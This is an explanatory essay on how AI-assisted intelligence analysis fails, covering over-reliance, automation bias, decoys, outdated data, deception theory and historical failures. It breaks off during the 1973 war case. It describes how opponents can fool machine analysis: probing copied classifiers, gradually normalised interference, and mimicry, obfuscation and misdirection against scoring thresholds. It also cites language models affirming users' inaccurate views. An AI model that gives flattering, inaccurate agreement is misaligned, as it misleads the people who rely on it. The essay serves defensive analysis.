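# How AI-Based Intelligence Analysis Can Fail: Over-Reliance and Manipulated Data

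## How intelligence services use AI, and where an analysis can go wrong

Intelligence analysis turns collected information into judgements about what an opponent is doing or will do. Intelligence services now use AI for part of this work, including finding vehicles in satellite pictures, translating intercepted calls, ranking documents by relevance and, more recently, drafting conclusions. A decision-support system is a program that sorts data and recommends a conclusion or an action, which a person may accept or reject. Analysts have relied partly on databases and search tools for decades, but the newer tools do more of the work of turning raw data into judgements.

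This dependence raises two questions. The first is whether it lets an opponent mislead a service by distorting the data that its machines take in. The second is whether, when a service that uses AI gets something badly wrong, the failure comes from over-trust in the AI or from human and organisational causes that would have produced the same mistake without any software. The second question has become pressing because of the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, which was a warning failure (a failure to foresee an attack or to act on signs of it), and the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026.

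### From collection to judgement

Martin's *AI and expertise*, an essay that a counterintelligence analyst published under a pen name, describes how policymakers and military planners rely on intelligence services to observe what they cannot observe themselves, such as a foreign government's deliberations or an enemy's missile site. They also rely on the services to interpret those observations.

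Intelligence work begins with collection. Satellites and aircraft take pictures, listening stations intercept communications, case officers recruit people with access to secrets, and staff gather open sources such as news broadcasts and social media. People or software then process this material to make it usable. They label objects in images, transcribe and translate calls, and set aside whatever is irrelevant, which is most of it. An analyst weighs the remaining evidence and writes a judgement for a decision-maker. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes replacing this sequence with a model in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time. The sequence is still more useful for tracing an error, because each step relies on the output of the one before it, including any mistakes.

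Intelligence services use AI mostly to process data, because they collect more than any workforce could look at. By 2023 the US agency that handles imagery and maps was taking in 70,000 new data points a second, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet.

The best-known imagery system is Maven, which began as Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied computer vision (models that locate and label objects in pictures) to military video and satellite images. The software that grew out of the programme, the Maven Smart System, also does data fusion, combining those detections with reports from other sources on one map. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief on how spy agencies should modernise credits Maven with changing the economics of imagery support to troops. It adds that some AI-generated products now reach senior policymakers with minimal human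 involvement.

The same piece describes how the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, processes intercepted speech with its Human Language Technology program. The software identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages, so analysts can sort millions of intercepts and focus on the relevant fraction. For open sources, the CIA built OSIRIS, which uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to summarise huge volumes of public material and answer analysts' questions about it. The agency's technology chief told Fortune (2024) that OSIRIS was the only use of such a model that the CIA had disclosed. He said other algorithms processed foreign-language media, including video. As far as outsiders can tell, the recruiting of human sources has changed least.

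In 2026 the CIA announced that it would extend its use of AI to analysis itself. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech on 9 April that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts against the profession's standards and flag trends. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the tools "won't do the thinking for our analysts". The agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, reports that some of these involved data processing and translation. The agency had also used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) gives a two-year deadline for putting the coworkers in every analytic platform.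 Ellis expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

The assurance is in tension with the plan. Key judgements are the conclusions of an intelligence report, and a busy reader may read nothing else. An analyst who starts from a machine's draft of them is editing conclusions she did not reach. The press accounts of the first AI-generated report do not describe its subject or any checks on it. The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, has openly accepted some risk in order to adopt AI sooner. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech."

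### How little is public about reliance

Most public descriptions of these systems come from officials promoting them or from commentators who want faster adoption. These descriptions establish that the tools exist, but there is almost no public information on how often analysts accept a translation without listening to the call, or send off a draft largely as the machine wrote it.

Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, an inquiry centred on the United Kingdom, had to rely on leaked documents, cryptic procurement requests and public statements, and concluded that the services use AI tools "almost entirely in secret". Its findings are therefore hedged. Agencies "appear" to use AI to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data, and the AI can "likely" map relationships, predict movement and identify targets. Privacy International campaigns against state surveillance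 and tends to interpret fragmentary evidence pessimistically, but the hedging is itself decent evidence that outsiders cannot measure how much the services use AI. The findings also concern what the tools can do, and a service could have all of them and still check each output by hand.

Brendan Horsley, New Zealand's inspector-general of intelligence and security, had access to the classified detail when he reviewed the country's two intelligence services. His report, *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026), found that neither service had let AI make decisions or relied on AI outputs for decisions. Staff used AI to speed up slow work, such as triaging large or unstructured data for further human analysis. Horsley's "impression" was that both services understood the need for a person to verify AI outputs.

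This is only somewhat reassuring, because triage determines what analysts never see. If software sets aside nine calls in ten, analysts can apply their independent judgement only to the one that remains. The finding also concerns two cautious services in a small country and does not transfer to the CIA, which has announced that machines will draft judgements.

### One report, four points of failure

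In an invented example of how an analysis can go wrong, a satellite photographs a railway yard thirty kilometres from a tense border. A computer-vision model marks forty tanks on flatbed wagons. Fusion software finds the yard listed in a database of military sites as the depot of an armoured brigade, and pairs the picture with an intercepted call. In the machine translation of the call, a railway official promises to clear the line by Friday. A language model writes that the brigade is likely to move to the border this week. An analyst tidies the wording and sends it to the defence minister, who calls up reserves, but Friday passes without the brigade arriving.

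Perhaps the input was false because the tanks were inflatable decoys and the railway official knew who was listening. The model's count would still be correct, since there were forty tank-shaped objects in the yard. Manipulated input is data that an opponent has falsified, planted or withheld to mislead. The definition includes withholding because an opponent can also park real tanks under a roof, so that satellite images show an empty yard.

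The input may also have been out of date. The brigade left two years ago, and the yard now belongs to a firm that scraps old tanks. The photograph is genuine, and the database entry was correct when someone typed it, but no one has updated it since. To the minister, this looks just like deception, but it needs a different remedy, because searching for enemy decoys would leave the outdated entry in place. The service can tell the two cases apart by checking the data's provenance, the record of where it came from and how it entered the system.

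Third, the model may have misread a true and current input. The wagons may have carried combine harvesters under tarpaulins, or the official may have said that he would close the line on Friday. In an evasion attack, an opponent deliberately alters an object or a signal so that a trained model misreads it. Models also make such mistakes without any interference.

Finally, people may have misused sound output. Suppose the tanks were real and the draft said the move was "likely". On the official American scale, that word means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, so between a fifth and nearly half of such forecasts should be wrong. If the minister's staff dropped the word and treated the move as certain, the fault is theirs. People can also dismiss a sound warning. In that case the brigade does march, as the draft warned, but the head of the desk had shelved the warning because everyone was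 sure the neighbour was bluffing.

Of the four kinds of failure, only false input requires an opponent. The failures can also combine, so that one event involves both wrong data and human failure. For example, a decoy causes harm when nobody opens the photograph, and an outdated entry causes harm when a procedure accepts it without a date check.

### Too much trust and too little

Over-reliance means trusting a system more than its accuracy in the task at hand warrants. It can be a personal habit or the result of an organisational rule. If a service allows only two minutes for each alert, its analysts have to over-rely on the system, however sceptical they are. According to the modernisation essay in The Cipher Brief, US forces struck roughly 13,000 targets with AI support in their 38-day air campaign against Iran, or about 340 a day. That pace limits how long the average check could have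 taken, though it does not show that anyone skipped a check.

Automation bias is a person's tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it themselves. In the railway case, the analyst sees the label "tank, 94 per cent" and does not open the original photograph, although it is one click away.

Two kinds of mistake can result. An error of commission is acting on wrong machine advice, as when an analyst reports forty harvesters as tanks because the model labelled them that way. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when the model misses real tanks under netting in the next yard and nobody looks there. Omissions are harder to find afterwards because there is no bad report to review.

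Neither error proves automation bias, because an analyst may study the photograph for an hour and still mistake a good decoy for a tank.

The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting machine advice that is correct. After the embarrassment over the harvesters, the same analyst dismisses the next alert, which has correctly identified tanks. Aversion matters when assigning blame because a service with advanced AI can fail badly by ignoring it.

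### What the analytic standards demand

US intelligence services have written standards for reports like the one on the railway yard. Congress ordered common rules for analysis after the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the services, issued them in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current text is based on ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015).

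The directive tells analysts to describe whatever affects the quality and credibility of their sources. These factors include "possible denial and deception" (hiding true things and showing false ones) and the "age and continued currency of information". They cover the decoy and the old database entry, so the directive addressed both dangers well before language models arrived. It also sets out seven bands for expressing likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 per cent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 per cent). Analysts must distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the basis for the judgement, and may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. They must also separate evidence from assumption and judgement, and assess plausible alternatives.

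An AI summary makes each of these duties harder. A summary of two hundred social media posts keeps the common claim but tends to omit who made it. If most of the posts copy a single planted one, the claim appears to have many independent sources when it has only one.

AI tools can also blend fact and interpretation. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a US government analyst, gives a hypothetical example. A surveillance team notes that a suspected spy drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. A tool summarises this as "evasive" driving. That word is a judgement about motive, but an analyst who reads only the summary cannot tell that the tool inferred it. McMahon wants any such tool to quote and cite the original record and show the basis for every characterisation.

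AI can also lead analysts to misstate uncertainty. The "94 per cent" beside the tank is the model's score for a label, learned from its training examples. It doesn't measure whether the tank is a rubber decoy, so an analyst cannot use it on the directive's scale as the probability that a brigade is in the yard. When a language model writes "likely", it may be imitating the style of reports rather than estimating a probability.

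Directive 203 asks analysts to describe their methods, but McMahon points out that they may not know an AI tool generated the findings on which their analysis rests. Under ODNI's newer Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), recipients must be told when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, staff remain accountable for conclusions they draw with AI's help, and services must keep inputs and outputs traceable. However, traceability is required only "to the maximum extent practicable", and notification is not required where operations or security prevent it. A citation standard that ODNI signed in December 2024 also covers AI-generated reporting, according to Federal News Network.

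AI may help meet some of the demands. The essay on standards in The Cipher Brief says the rules should cover data inputs, prompts and the choice of model, and argues that software can now test rival hypotheses at a scale that was too laborious for people. Ellis's co-workers would also compare drafts with the standards. A program can readily confirm that a draft contains a paragraph on source quality, but comparing the draft with Directive 203 will not show whether the tanks in the photograph are rubber.

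## What deception theory predicts when the opponent knows a machine is watching

The inflatable tanks in the railway yard are an old trick, and scholars had a working theory of such tricks long before software analyzed images. Much of the theory is based on cases from the Second World War, because Britain and the United States declassified files on their wartime deceptions in the 1970s. Much of the other evidence comes from Barton Whaley's compilation of historical surprise attacks. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study funded by the CIA, drew general propositions from these cases. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) used experimental psychology to explain why the deceptions had worked.

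All these writers assumed that the target was a person or an organisation of people. Some of their theory also applies to a service whose models read the data first, but some of it needs changing.

### Hiding, showing and what the deceiver wants

Daniel and colleagues define deception as deliberately misrepresenting reality to gain a competitive advantage. Its core is cover, meaning secrecy and camouflage, because every deceiver has some truth to protect. Lying adds something false for the victim to look at. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) calls these two parts dissimulation (hiding) and simulation (showing).

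A deceiver has to change what the target believes, then change what the target does, and finally benefit from that action. Daniel and colleagues complain that historians often call a deception successful when it has only changed the target's beliefs. The complaint applies even more strongly to AI, because an opponent who makes a model mislabel a truck has not yet changed anyone's beliefs or caused anyone to send a division to the wrong place.

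The same authors distinguish two effects on the target. Ambiguity-increasing deception, or "A-type", adds possibilities until the target doesn't know what to believe. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies used Plan Bodyguard to threaten Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. The Germans did not find all of these threats plausible, but they kept forces in Norway and the Balkans that they needed in France.

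Misleading deception, or "M-type", makes the target certain of something false. Whaley wrote that German deception in 1941 left Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". Germany presented its troop build-up on the Soviet border as an exercise linked to the invasion of Britain, and encouraged Stalin's expectation that an ultimatum would come before any attack.

Misleading an opponent offers a larger reward than confusing one, because the target concentrates its forces in the wrong place. It is also harder to sustain, since prudent commanders hold some forces back for other contingencies, and a deception meant to mislead often only confuses. Even after Fortitude South persuaded the Germans that the main landing would come at Calais, they guarded the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg. But they kept powerful forces near Calais for six weeks after the real landing.

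### Why it pays to confirm what the target believes

Heuer concluded that it is far easier to reinforce a target's existing belief than to change it. People form impressions quickly and revise them slowly. Analysts are especially prone to this because their information arrives in small pieces, and no single piece seems important enough to overturn the current view. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, a US review found that analysts had been hastily comparing each day's reports with the previous day's, without going back over the accumulated evidence.

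Once the target believes a deception, it helps sustain it. The British once tried to discredit a German agent whom they secretly controlled, hoping to make their other double agents look more reliable. They made his disloyalty increasingly obvious, but the Germans still refused to believe it. Stalin's expectation of a German ultimatum seems to have begun with an ordinary rumour, which Hitler noticed and then encouraged.

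Whaley's figures, as Heuer reports them, fit this account. In 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968, deception succeeded in 91 per cent of the cases where someone tried it, and 79 per cent of the cases exploited what the target already thought. The success rate is probably too high as an estimate for deception in general, because a ruse that the target ignored is less likely to enter the historical record. The finding that warnings leaked in every case, and that surprise or deception succeeded anyway, is more reliable.

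Deceivers can sometimes reverse what an opponent believes. In 1943 the Germans rightly expected the Allies to invade Sicily. The British floated a corpse ashore with false plans pointing to Sardinia, and Hitler changed his orders soon after reading the intelligence report on the plans. Daniel and colleagues treat such successes as exceptions and attribute them to a large amount of contrary information arriving quickly.

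Deception that confirms what the target already believes is the most common kind and the hardest to tell apart from an ordinary mistake, which makes it harder to assign blame. Egypt and Syria planted signals of calm before they attacked Israel in 1973, but Israeli analysts already thought an attack unlikely. Daniel and colleagues conclude that nobody can know whether the Israelis would have felt just as secure without the planted signals.

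### The deceiver's need for feedback

A planted clue can fail because it reaches the target garbled, or because the target misreads it, dismisses it or never notices it. The deceiver may have to continue without knowing which of these has happened.

During the war, the British could tell unusually well whether the Germans believed their deceptions, because the ULTRA programme decrypted German messages. The officer who controlled British deception gave ULTRA full credit for sustaining his more complicated schemes. The Allies had expected the Calais story to collapse soon after the landings, but when they saw that the Germans still believed it, they kept it going for nearly two months.

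Feedback of that quality is rare, and a target that discovers the deception can pretend to believe it and send back false feedback.

### What changes when a model reads the data first

A trained image classifier usually gives the same answer to the same picture. An opponent who obtains the model, or something close to it, can therefore test a camouflage pattern thousands of times before painting any vehicles. This provides some of the feedback that the British needed ULTRA to get. The opponent learns how the model labels the picture, but not how an analyst or a minister will interpret that label. The feedback also depends on access to the model, which an intelligence service can keep secret and retrain without notice. Experiments are needed to determine how well a trick developed on one model works on another.

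If forty offices run the same model, one deceptive pattern can produce the same error in all of them, and their agreement will look like confirmation. A wartime double agent, by contrast, deceived his own handlers, and a different officer might have grown suspicious.

Signs of a deception may lie in material that triage software has set aside. Daniel and colleagues describe "gatekeepers" in intelligence agencies who decide which reports reach the decision-makers, and the software adds another by filtering what reaches the analyst. Heuer advises anyone looking for deception to consider what evidence should be present but is missing. An analyst who has only a summary and no list of what the software discarded will find this difficult.

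Wartime deceivers lost many signals because nobody on the other side was paying attention. Software that reads every intercept and every post will miss fewer planted clues. Deceivers could also exploit a detection system that keeps relearning what is normal from recent data, by introducing interference gradually. The Germans did this to British radar operators before two German warships dashed through the English Channel in February 1942. They increased their jamming so slowly that the operators came to regard it as normal.

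A deceiver's main advantage is the target's attachment to a belief. Using a machine does not remove that advantage, even though a machine has no reputation to protect, because people build their preconceptions into the system. They train it to find signs of past attacks, and they choose which indicators it follows and how strong a signal must be to raise an alarm. Language models can also reinforce an analyst's beliefs. In an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, three former intelligence officers, who say they are not AI experts, compare a chatbot to a human source who has learned what his handlers want to hear. They cite research that found models affirming users' views even when the views were inaccurate. The comparison is only an analogy, but it suggests that a planted document that agrees with the analyst's theory may go unchallenged by a tool that also tends to agree with her.

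Strom (2021), in *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a US Marine Corps master's thesis, argued that soldiers would have to learn to deceive machines because machines feel no fear and will not take cover from suppressing fire.

### Mimicry, obfuscation and misdirection

Pareschi (2026), in *Analytic Abduction*, worked out what an opponent might do against a system that scores rival explanations numerically. Abduction means reasoning from observations to the explanation that best fits them. In Pareschi's design, a language model proposes several explanations and the system scores each one. It commits to an explanation only if its score passes a threshold and beats that of the nearest incompatible rival by a set margin. Users set a higher threshold where a wrong answer would do more harm.

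In a worked example about a disease outbreak, three explanations score 0.83, 0.78 and 0.76, all above the threshold of 0.70. But the best leads the second by only about 0.05, and the rule requires a lead of 0.09. The system therefore reports all three instead of choosing one, lists the evidence that would separate them, and recommends measures that make sense under any of them.

A virus does not care how epidemiologists reason, but a hacker may. Pareschi's second example concerns a defender who is trying to work out who is behind a computer intrusion and what they want. It describes three ways to exploit the rule:

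- In mimicry, the attacker copies the known habits of a different group. The explanation that blames this other group scores highly, and the defender retaliates against the wrong party or prepares for the wrong next move.
- In obfuscation, the attacker makes sure that no coherent explanation scores well. The system keeps suspending judgement, and the delay gives the attacker time.
- In misdirection by overcommitment, the attacker works out which wrong explanation the defender is already inclined to accept and supplies evidence for it until it clears both the threshold and the margin. The defender then acts with confidence on a conclusion that the attacker built.

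Obfuscation is A-type deception and the other two are varieties of M-type, so the classical theory still largely applies. The difference is that the opponent now has a published threshold to aim at, whereas Stalin published no threshold for believing that an invasion was coming. Setting the threshold also creates a dilemma for the defender, because a stricter one makes misdirection harder but obfuscation easier.

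Pareschi proposes one defence, checking how the pieces of evidence fit together as well as whether each is familiar. An intruder may use only well-known techniques but combine them in a way that no known group has before, and this mismatch is a reason to hold off judgement. Pareschi concedes that no method of inference can fully neutralise an adversary who models that method. The paper's cyber scenario is stylised, with scores calculated from inputs that Pareschi chose. It shows that the three tactics are coherent, but not how often anyone uses them against an intelligence service.

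### When silence is misleading

Hiding is especially dangerous to automated warning because a blinded system issues no warning, just as it would if the border were peaceful. People are poor at noticing what is missing. Heuer describes an experiment in which experts received a fault tree, a diagram of everything that might go wrong with a piece of equipment. Those whose diagrams had branches missing should have spotted the gaps easily, but they did not, and their judgements suffered.

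Some arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose a service thinks there is a 5 per cent chance, in any given month, that a neighbour is preparing an attack. This starting estimate is called the prior. The service's alarm sounds in 90 per cent of months with real preparations and 10 per cent of quiet months.

Out of 1,000 such months, 50 contain preparations, and the alarm misses 5 of them. It also stays silent in 855 of the 950 months without preparations. So 5 of the 860 silent months, or about 0.6 per cent, contain preparations. An analyst who hears no alarm can therefore lower her estimate of the chance of preparations from one in twenty to roughly one in 170.

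Now suppose the opponent learns what triggers the alarm and hides so well that only 10 per cent of real preparations set it off. The alarm misses 45 of the 50 dangerous months. Of the 900 silent months, 45 are dangerous, or 5 per cent. The alarm is now worthless, because it sounds equally often whether or not an attack is coming. The analyst still puts the chance of danger in a silent month at 0.6 per cent, because she is using the accuracy the alarm achieved in its tests.

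The analyst would not notice the problem in her daily work, because false alarms are as frequent as before and she learns of missed preparations only when the attack comes. She is over-relying on the system, even though her arithmetic is right and she has no bad habit to correct. She could protect herself by estimating the chance that the opponent has learned to evade the alarm. If she puts that chance at one in four, the risk that preparations are under way when the alarm is silent is about 1.7 per cent, three times her earlier figure. However, it is difficult to find a basis for the one-in-four estimate.

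### When three reports are really one

Showing exploits a different weakness, the enemy's reliance on corroboration. A planner at the Allied headquarters in Europe wrote in 1944 that an enemy reacts to information from one source only when it is "confirmed by at least one other". Deceivers therefore try to supply the confirmation themselves.

A report's strength can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a neighbour is moving missiles to an island. A news article, an AI summary of social media posts and an allied service then each report the move, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 3.

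If the reports are independent, the ratios multiply to 27 (3 × 3 × 3), so the odds become 27 to 9, or 3 to 1, and the probability rises to 75 per cent. But if the journalist, the people posting and the ally all relied on the same forged shipping document, their reports count as only one, so the odds are 3 to 9 and the probability is 25 per cent. A government might send ships at 75 per cent, but at 25 per cent it would probably ask for another satellite pass.

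Even 25 per cent is too high once the service knows that an opponent planted the document. The ratio of 3 is correct only if such a document appears three times as often when missiles really are moving. If the opponent would have planted it in either case, it is not evidence of movement, and the probability stays at 10 per cent. Analysts can bring the figure down from 75 to 25 per cent by tracing provenance to a common document, but to bring it down to 10 they also need to know who made the document and why.

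Besides leaving out who made a claim, AI tools can erase signs that several reports came from the same source. People who copy from one source often keep the same odd phrase or misspelt name, and a careful reader notices it. Software that translates and paraphrases each report separately may remove these traces.

### The case that more sensors make deception harder

The classical texts also make a good argument on the other side, which is that a deceiver must control the target's sources of information or keep them consistent with one another, and each additional source makes this harder. The British managed this at home, where German air reconnaissance was in decline and they had turned the whole German spy network. In the Mediterranean, independent German agents kept reporting what they saw, and deception was less precise and less predictable. Daniel and colleagues warn that a few discordant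 reports can cast doubt on even a well-orchestrated set of false clues.

Modern collection gives the target many more such reports. A real armoured brigade has a radar signature, gives off heat, leaves tracks, burns fuel and uses radios. A rubber brigade that only has to fool an optical satellite is cheap, but one that must also fool radar, thermal cameras and intercept stations costs far more and needs better coordination. Software can compare all these signs for every site, every day. It can also recalculate from the whole record whenever new data arrives, which the hurried analysts of 1973 did not do.

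Adding an independent source reduces the error in both examples. In the missile example, a radar satellite that the opponent cannot influence might pass over the island and detect no missiles. If that result is ten times more likely when there are no missiles, the probability that they are there falls from 75 per cent to 23 per cent, even if nobody has discovered the forgery. In the border example, a second, independent alarm with the same accuracy as the first would still detect nine out of ten preparations by an opponent who had beaten only the first. When both alarms are silent, the risk would then be 0.6 per cent instead of 5 per cent. The analyst, who trusts both alarms, would still estimate the risk as lower than it is, but she would be overlooking a much smaller danger.

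Checks against known capabilities can also defeat a deception. In 1943 the Allies simulated an invasion of France to draw German forces westward, but German intelligence correctly judged that Britain lacked the resources for a real one. The British responded by inventing more divisions. By the following year they had convinced the Germans that a force of 35 to 40 divisions was about twice that size.

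The argument for more sensors is strongest when the channels are physically different, the opponent cannot influence at least one of them, and contradictions between them reach someone with the time and authority to act. It is also stronger against an opponent who has to fake or conceal something large. These conditions often hold when analysts are trying to determine whether an armoured brigade is in a particular yard.

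They hold less often when the question is what a government intends. Sensors cannot detect a leader's change of mind, and the opponent can plant false information in the relevant sources (speeches, leaks, intercepted conversations). Heuer observed that better technical collection had helped with specific, limited questions but had done little for estimates of intentions. He also cited experiments in which extra information generally left people's accuracy unchanged while raising their confidence.

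Multiple sensors may also provide fewer independent checks than they appear to, if one model interprets all their data or the fusion software identifies every site from the same database. Only a deceiver who wants the target to believe one false story needs to keep the channels consistent. An opponent who just wants to cause confusion can plant contradictions, and every new channel provides another place to put them.

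Telling analysts to be more suspicious is also not enough. Whaley found ten cases in which the enemy obtained one side's detailed attack plans beforehand. The enemy believed all five sets that were fake and dismissed four of the five genuine sets as fakes. Heuer explains that a suspicious analyst tends to discard reports that don't fit her existing view, and one of these may be the only true report she has. An automated cross-check can also discard true reports if its designers have set it to treat unusual readings as noise.

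## Competing explanations of intelligence failure, and how to tell them apart

An enemy decoy explains why a service held false data, but not why nobody in the service caught the mistake. Writers on intelligence and military accidents usually blame people who trust a machine too much, organisations that work badly, or analysts and leaders who cling to a belief. Each diagnosis leads to a different remedy. For example, retraining analysts will not help if the report they missed was in a database they could not search.

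### People who trust the machine too much

The over-reliance explanation is stronger if it assumes that analysts are sensible rather than lazy. If a tool has been right 500 times in a row, checking it again seems like a waste of time, so the rare error gets through. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people missed more errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Improving a tool can therefore make people less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

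Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe a civilian case that predates modern AI. A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. People at the Post Office accepted that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves, despite substantial evidence that the software was wrong. They had years to investigate, so over-trust in the software is a plausible explanation. But a researcher who studied the scandal called it a "gross failure of management", which is a different explanation.

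### Organisations that fail

Amy Zegart's *Spying Blind* (2007), a study of the CIA and the FBI before the 11 September 2001 attacks, mainly blames the agencies' structure, culture and incentives. The CIA learned in January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, held a US visa, but it did not get him onto a watchlist until late August 2001. By then he was already in the country, and he became one of the hijackers. Even an unbiased FBI analyst might not have known to look for him.

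Staff cuts and lost skills take longer to cause a failure. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita discuss Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice disrupted its speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The crew stalled the aircraft, and critics worried that automation had left pilots with too little practice at flying in difficult conditions. Similarly, an intelligence service that uses software to translate its intercepts for ten years and doesn't replace the linguists who retire may have nobody left who can spot a bad translation. An analyst who passes one on will appear to have automation bias, when in fact she couldn't check it because of staffing decisions made years earlier.

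Accident researchers disagree about how far organisations can prevent such failures. Charles Perrow, in his theory of "normal accidents", argues that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and where problems spread before anyone can intervene. Researchers in a rival school study "high reliability organisations", such as the US nuclear navy, which have run hazardous technology safely by deferring to experienced operators and learning from mistakes.

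In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) argues that both schools start their explanations too late, after a system has entered service. The US military usually buys software through a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements and a contractor builds to them. Future users mostly see the software near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that attributed 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage.

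In 1991, for example, a Patriot air-defence battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's tracking had lost precision because its computer had been running for so long. Specialists knew about the fault and had developed a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to go so long without rebooting.

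Ding's cases concern weapons and military operations, but an intelligence tool bought the same way could have the same weakness. If the people who write the requirements for fusion software don't ask for the date of each database entry, the analyst in the railway-yard example cannot see that the entry she is using is two years old.

### Analysts and leaders who hold a fixed belief

The third explanation is the oldest in the study of intelligence. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter asked how Japan had surprised the United States in 1941 even though American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages. She found plenty of signs of an attack, buried in irrelevant and contradictory material that she called noise. People noticed the signs that matched what they expected. No single person had all the signs, so her evidence also gives some support to the organisational explanation.

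Robert Jervis, in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), showed how a reasonable belief can become impossible to disprove before it is too late. In 1978 American analysts thought the Shah of Iran would crack down on protesters if they seriously threatened his rule. He held back, and the analysts took his restraint as a sign that he was safe. Jervis also examined the mistaken 2002 estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. He concluded that better analysis would have made the intelligence services less certain, but would probably not have reversed their judgement, because the available evidence made it plausible.

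In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures recur because their main causes are political and psychological. He thought the worst mistakes usually come from the leaders who receive intelligence rather than the people who collect or analyse it. He doubted that reorganisation would help much, because each reform has a drawback. A service that lowers its threshold for warnings will issue more false alarms, and leaders will stop listening. If it appoints a devil's advocate to challenge every judgement, colleagues learn to discount the objections because raising them is the advocate's job.

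Betts's pessimism is hard to refute because any new failure seems to confirm it, but he did not claim that every failure was unavoidable. His argument is most useful as a warning about AI tools meant to remove human bias, since a tool that is better at finding contrary evidence will not help if the minister has stopped reading that evidence.

### Whether the division is a false one

The division between machine and organisation may be artificial, because organisations decide how far their staff trust machines. Martin calls decision-makers' reliance on an intelligence service a delegation. A service that gives part of its work to software delegates again, and its managers choose the tool, write the manual and decide how many outputs a person will check.

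The 2024 study by Kahn and colleagues treats users, technical design and organisational policy as possible sources of automation bias. The 2026 paper, which Lauren Kahn also co-wrote, separates personal bias from organisational policy. If standard procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the later paper attributes the result to decisions at the top of the organisation, not to an operator's automation bias.

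One way to apply this distinction is to ask whether another competent analyst, with the same rules and the same amount of time, would probably have accepted the output too. If so, the service needs to change the rules, and replacing the analyst will achieve little.

An order to rely on a machine can also be right. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how the US Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from a carrier. The flight computer sets the angle more safely than they can. The Navy has good grounds for this order because it can see how every launch turns out. An intelligence service may wait years to learn whether a judgement was correct, or never find out, so it has much less basis for deciding how far to order its analysts to rely on a machine.

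### Five questions to ask of any case

The explanations differ over who had which information and what they could have done with it. Five questions can help to separate them:

1. **Would the service have failed without the tool?** If officers working from paper files would have made the same mistake, trust in software did not cause it. Nobody can rerun the event, but a comparable unit that lacked the tool, or used it differently, provides some evidence.
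2. **Did contrary evidence exist, and did the tool receive it?** Evidence in an unconnected database points to the organisation. If there was no contrary evidence anywhere, the failure may have been unavoidable with the collection available.
3. **Did a person see the contrary evidence and set it aside?** The fixed-belief explanation needs someone who did. If nobody saw the evidence, the reason may be a cluttered display, a triage filter or an analyst who trusted the tool and never looked.
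4. **Who decided how much checking to do?** An analyst who had an hour and used one minute made a personal choice. If her supervisor allowed only a minute, the supervisor chose for her.
5. **Was the input falsified or only wrong?** Only falsified input points to an opponent, and investigators need the data's provenance to tell.

The answers may well be mixed in a given case, because a leader's fixed belief can shape the rules an analyst follows. The questions are still useful because they can rule out some explanations, as three failures from before modern AI show.

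### The surprise attack of October 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces along the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights. Israeli military intelligence had believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles able to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis came to call this belief "the Concept". The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, blamed intelligence officers for holding to it too stubbornly and recommended removing Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence.

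No software sorted the reports or recommended a conclusion, so the case shows that a service can fail badly without over-trusting AI. The service had contrary evidence. Uri Bar-Joseph's *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005) describes a junior officer who wrote that Egypt's military exercise might be cover for war. His superior did not pass the assessment on. But senior analysts knew that Soviet families were leaving Egypt and Syria in a hurry. They could not explain the departures and still judged war unlikely.

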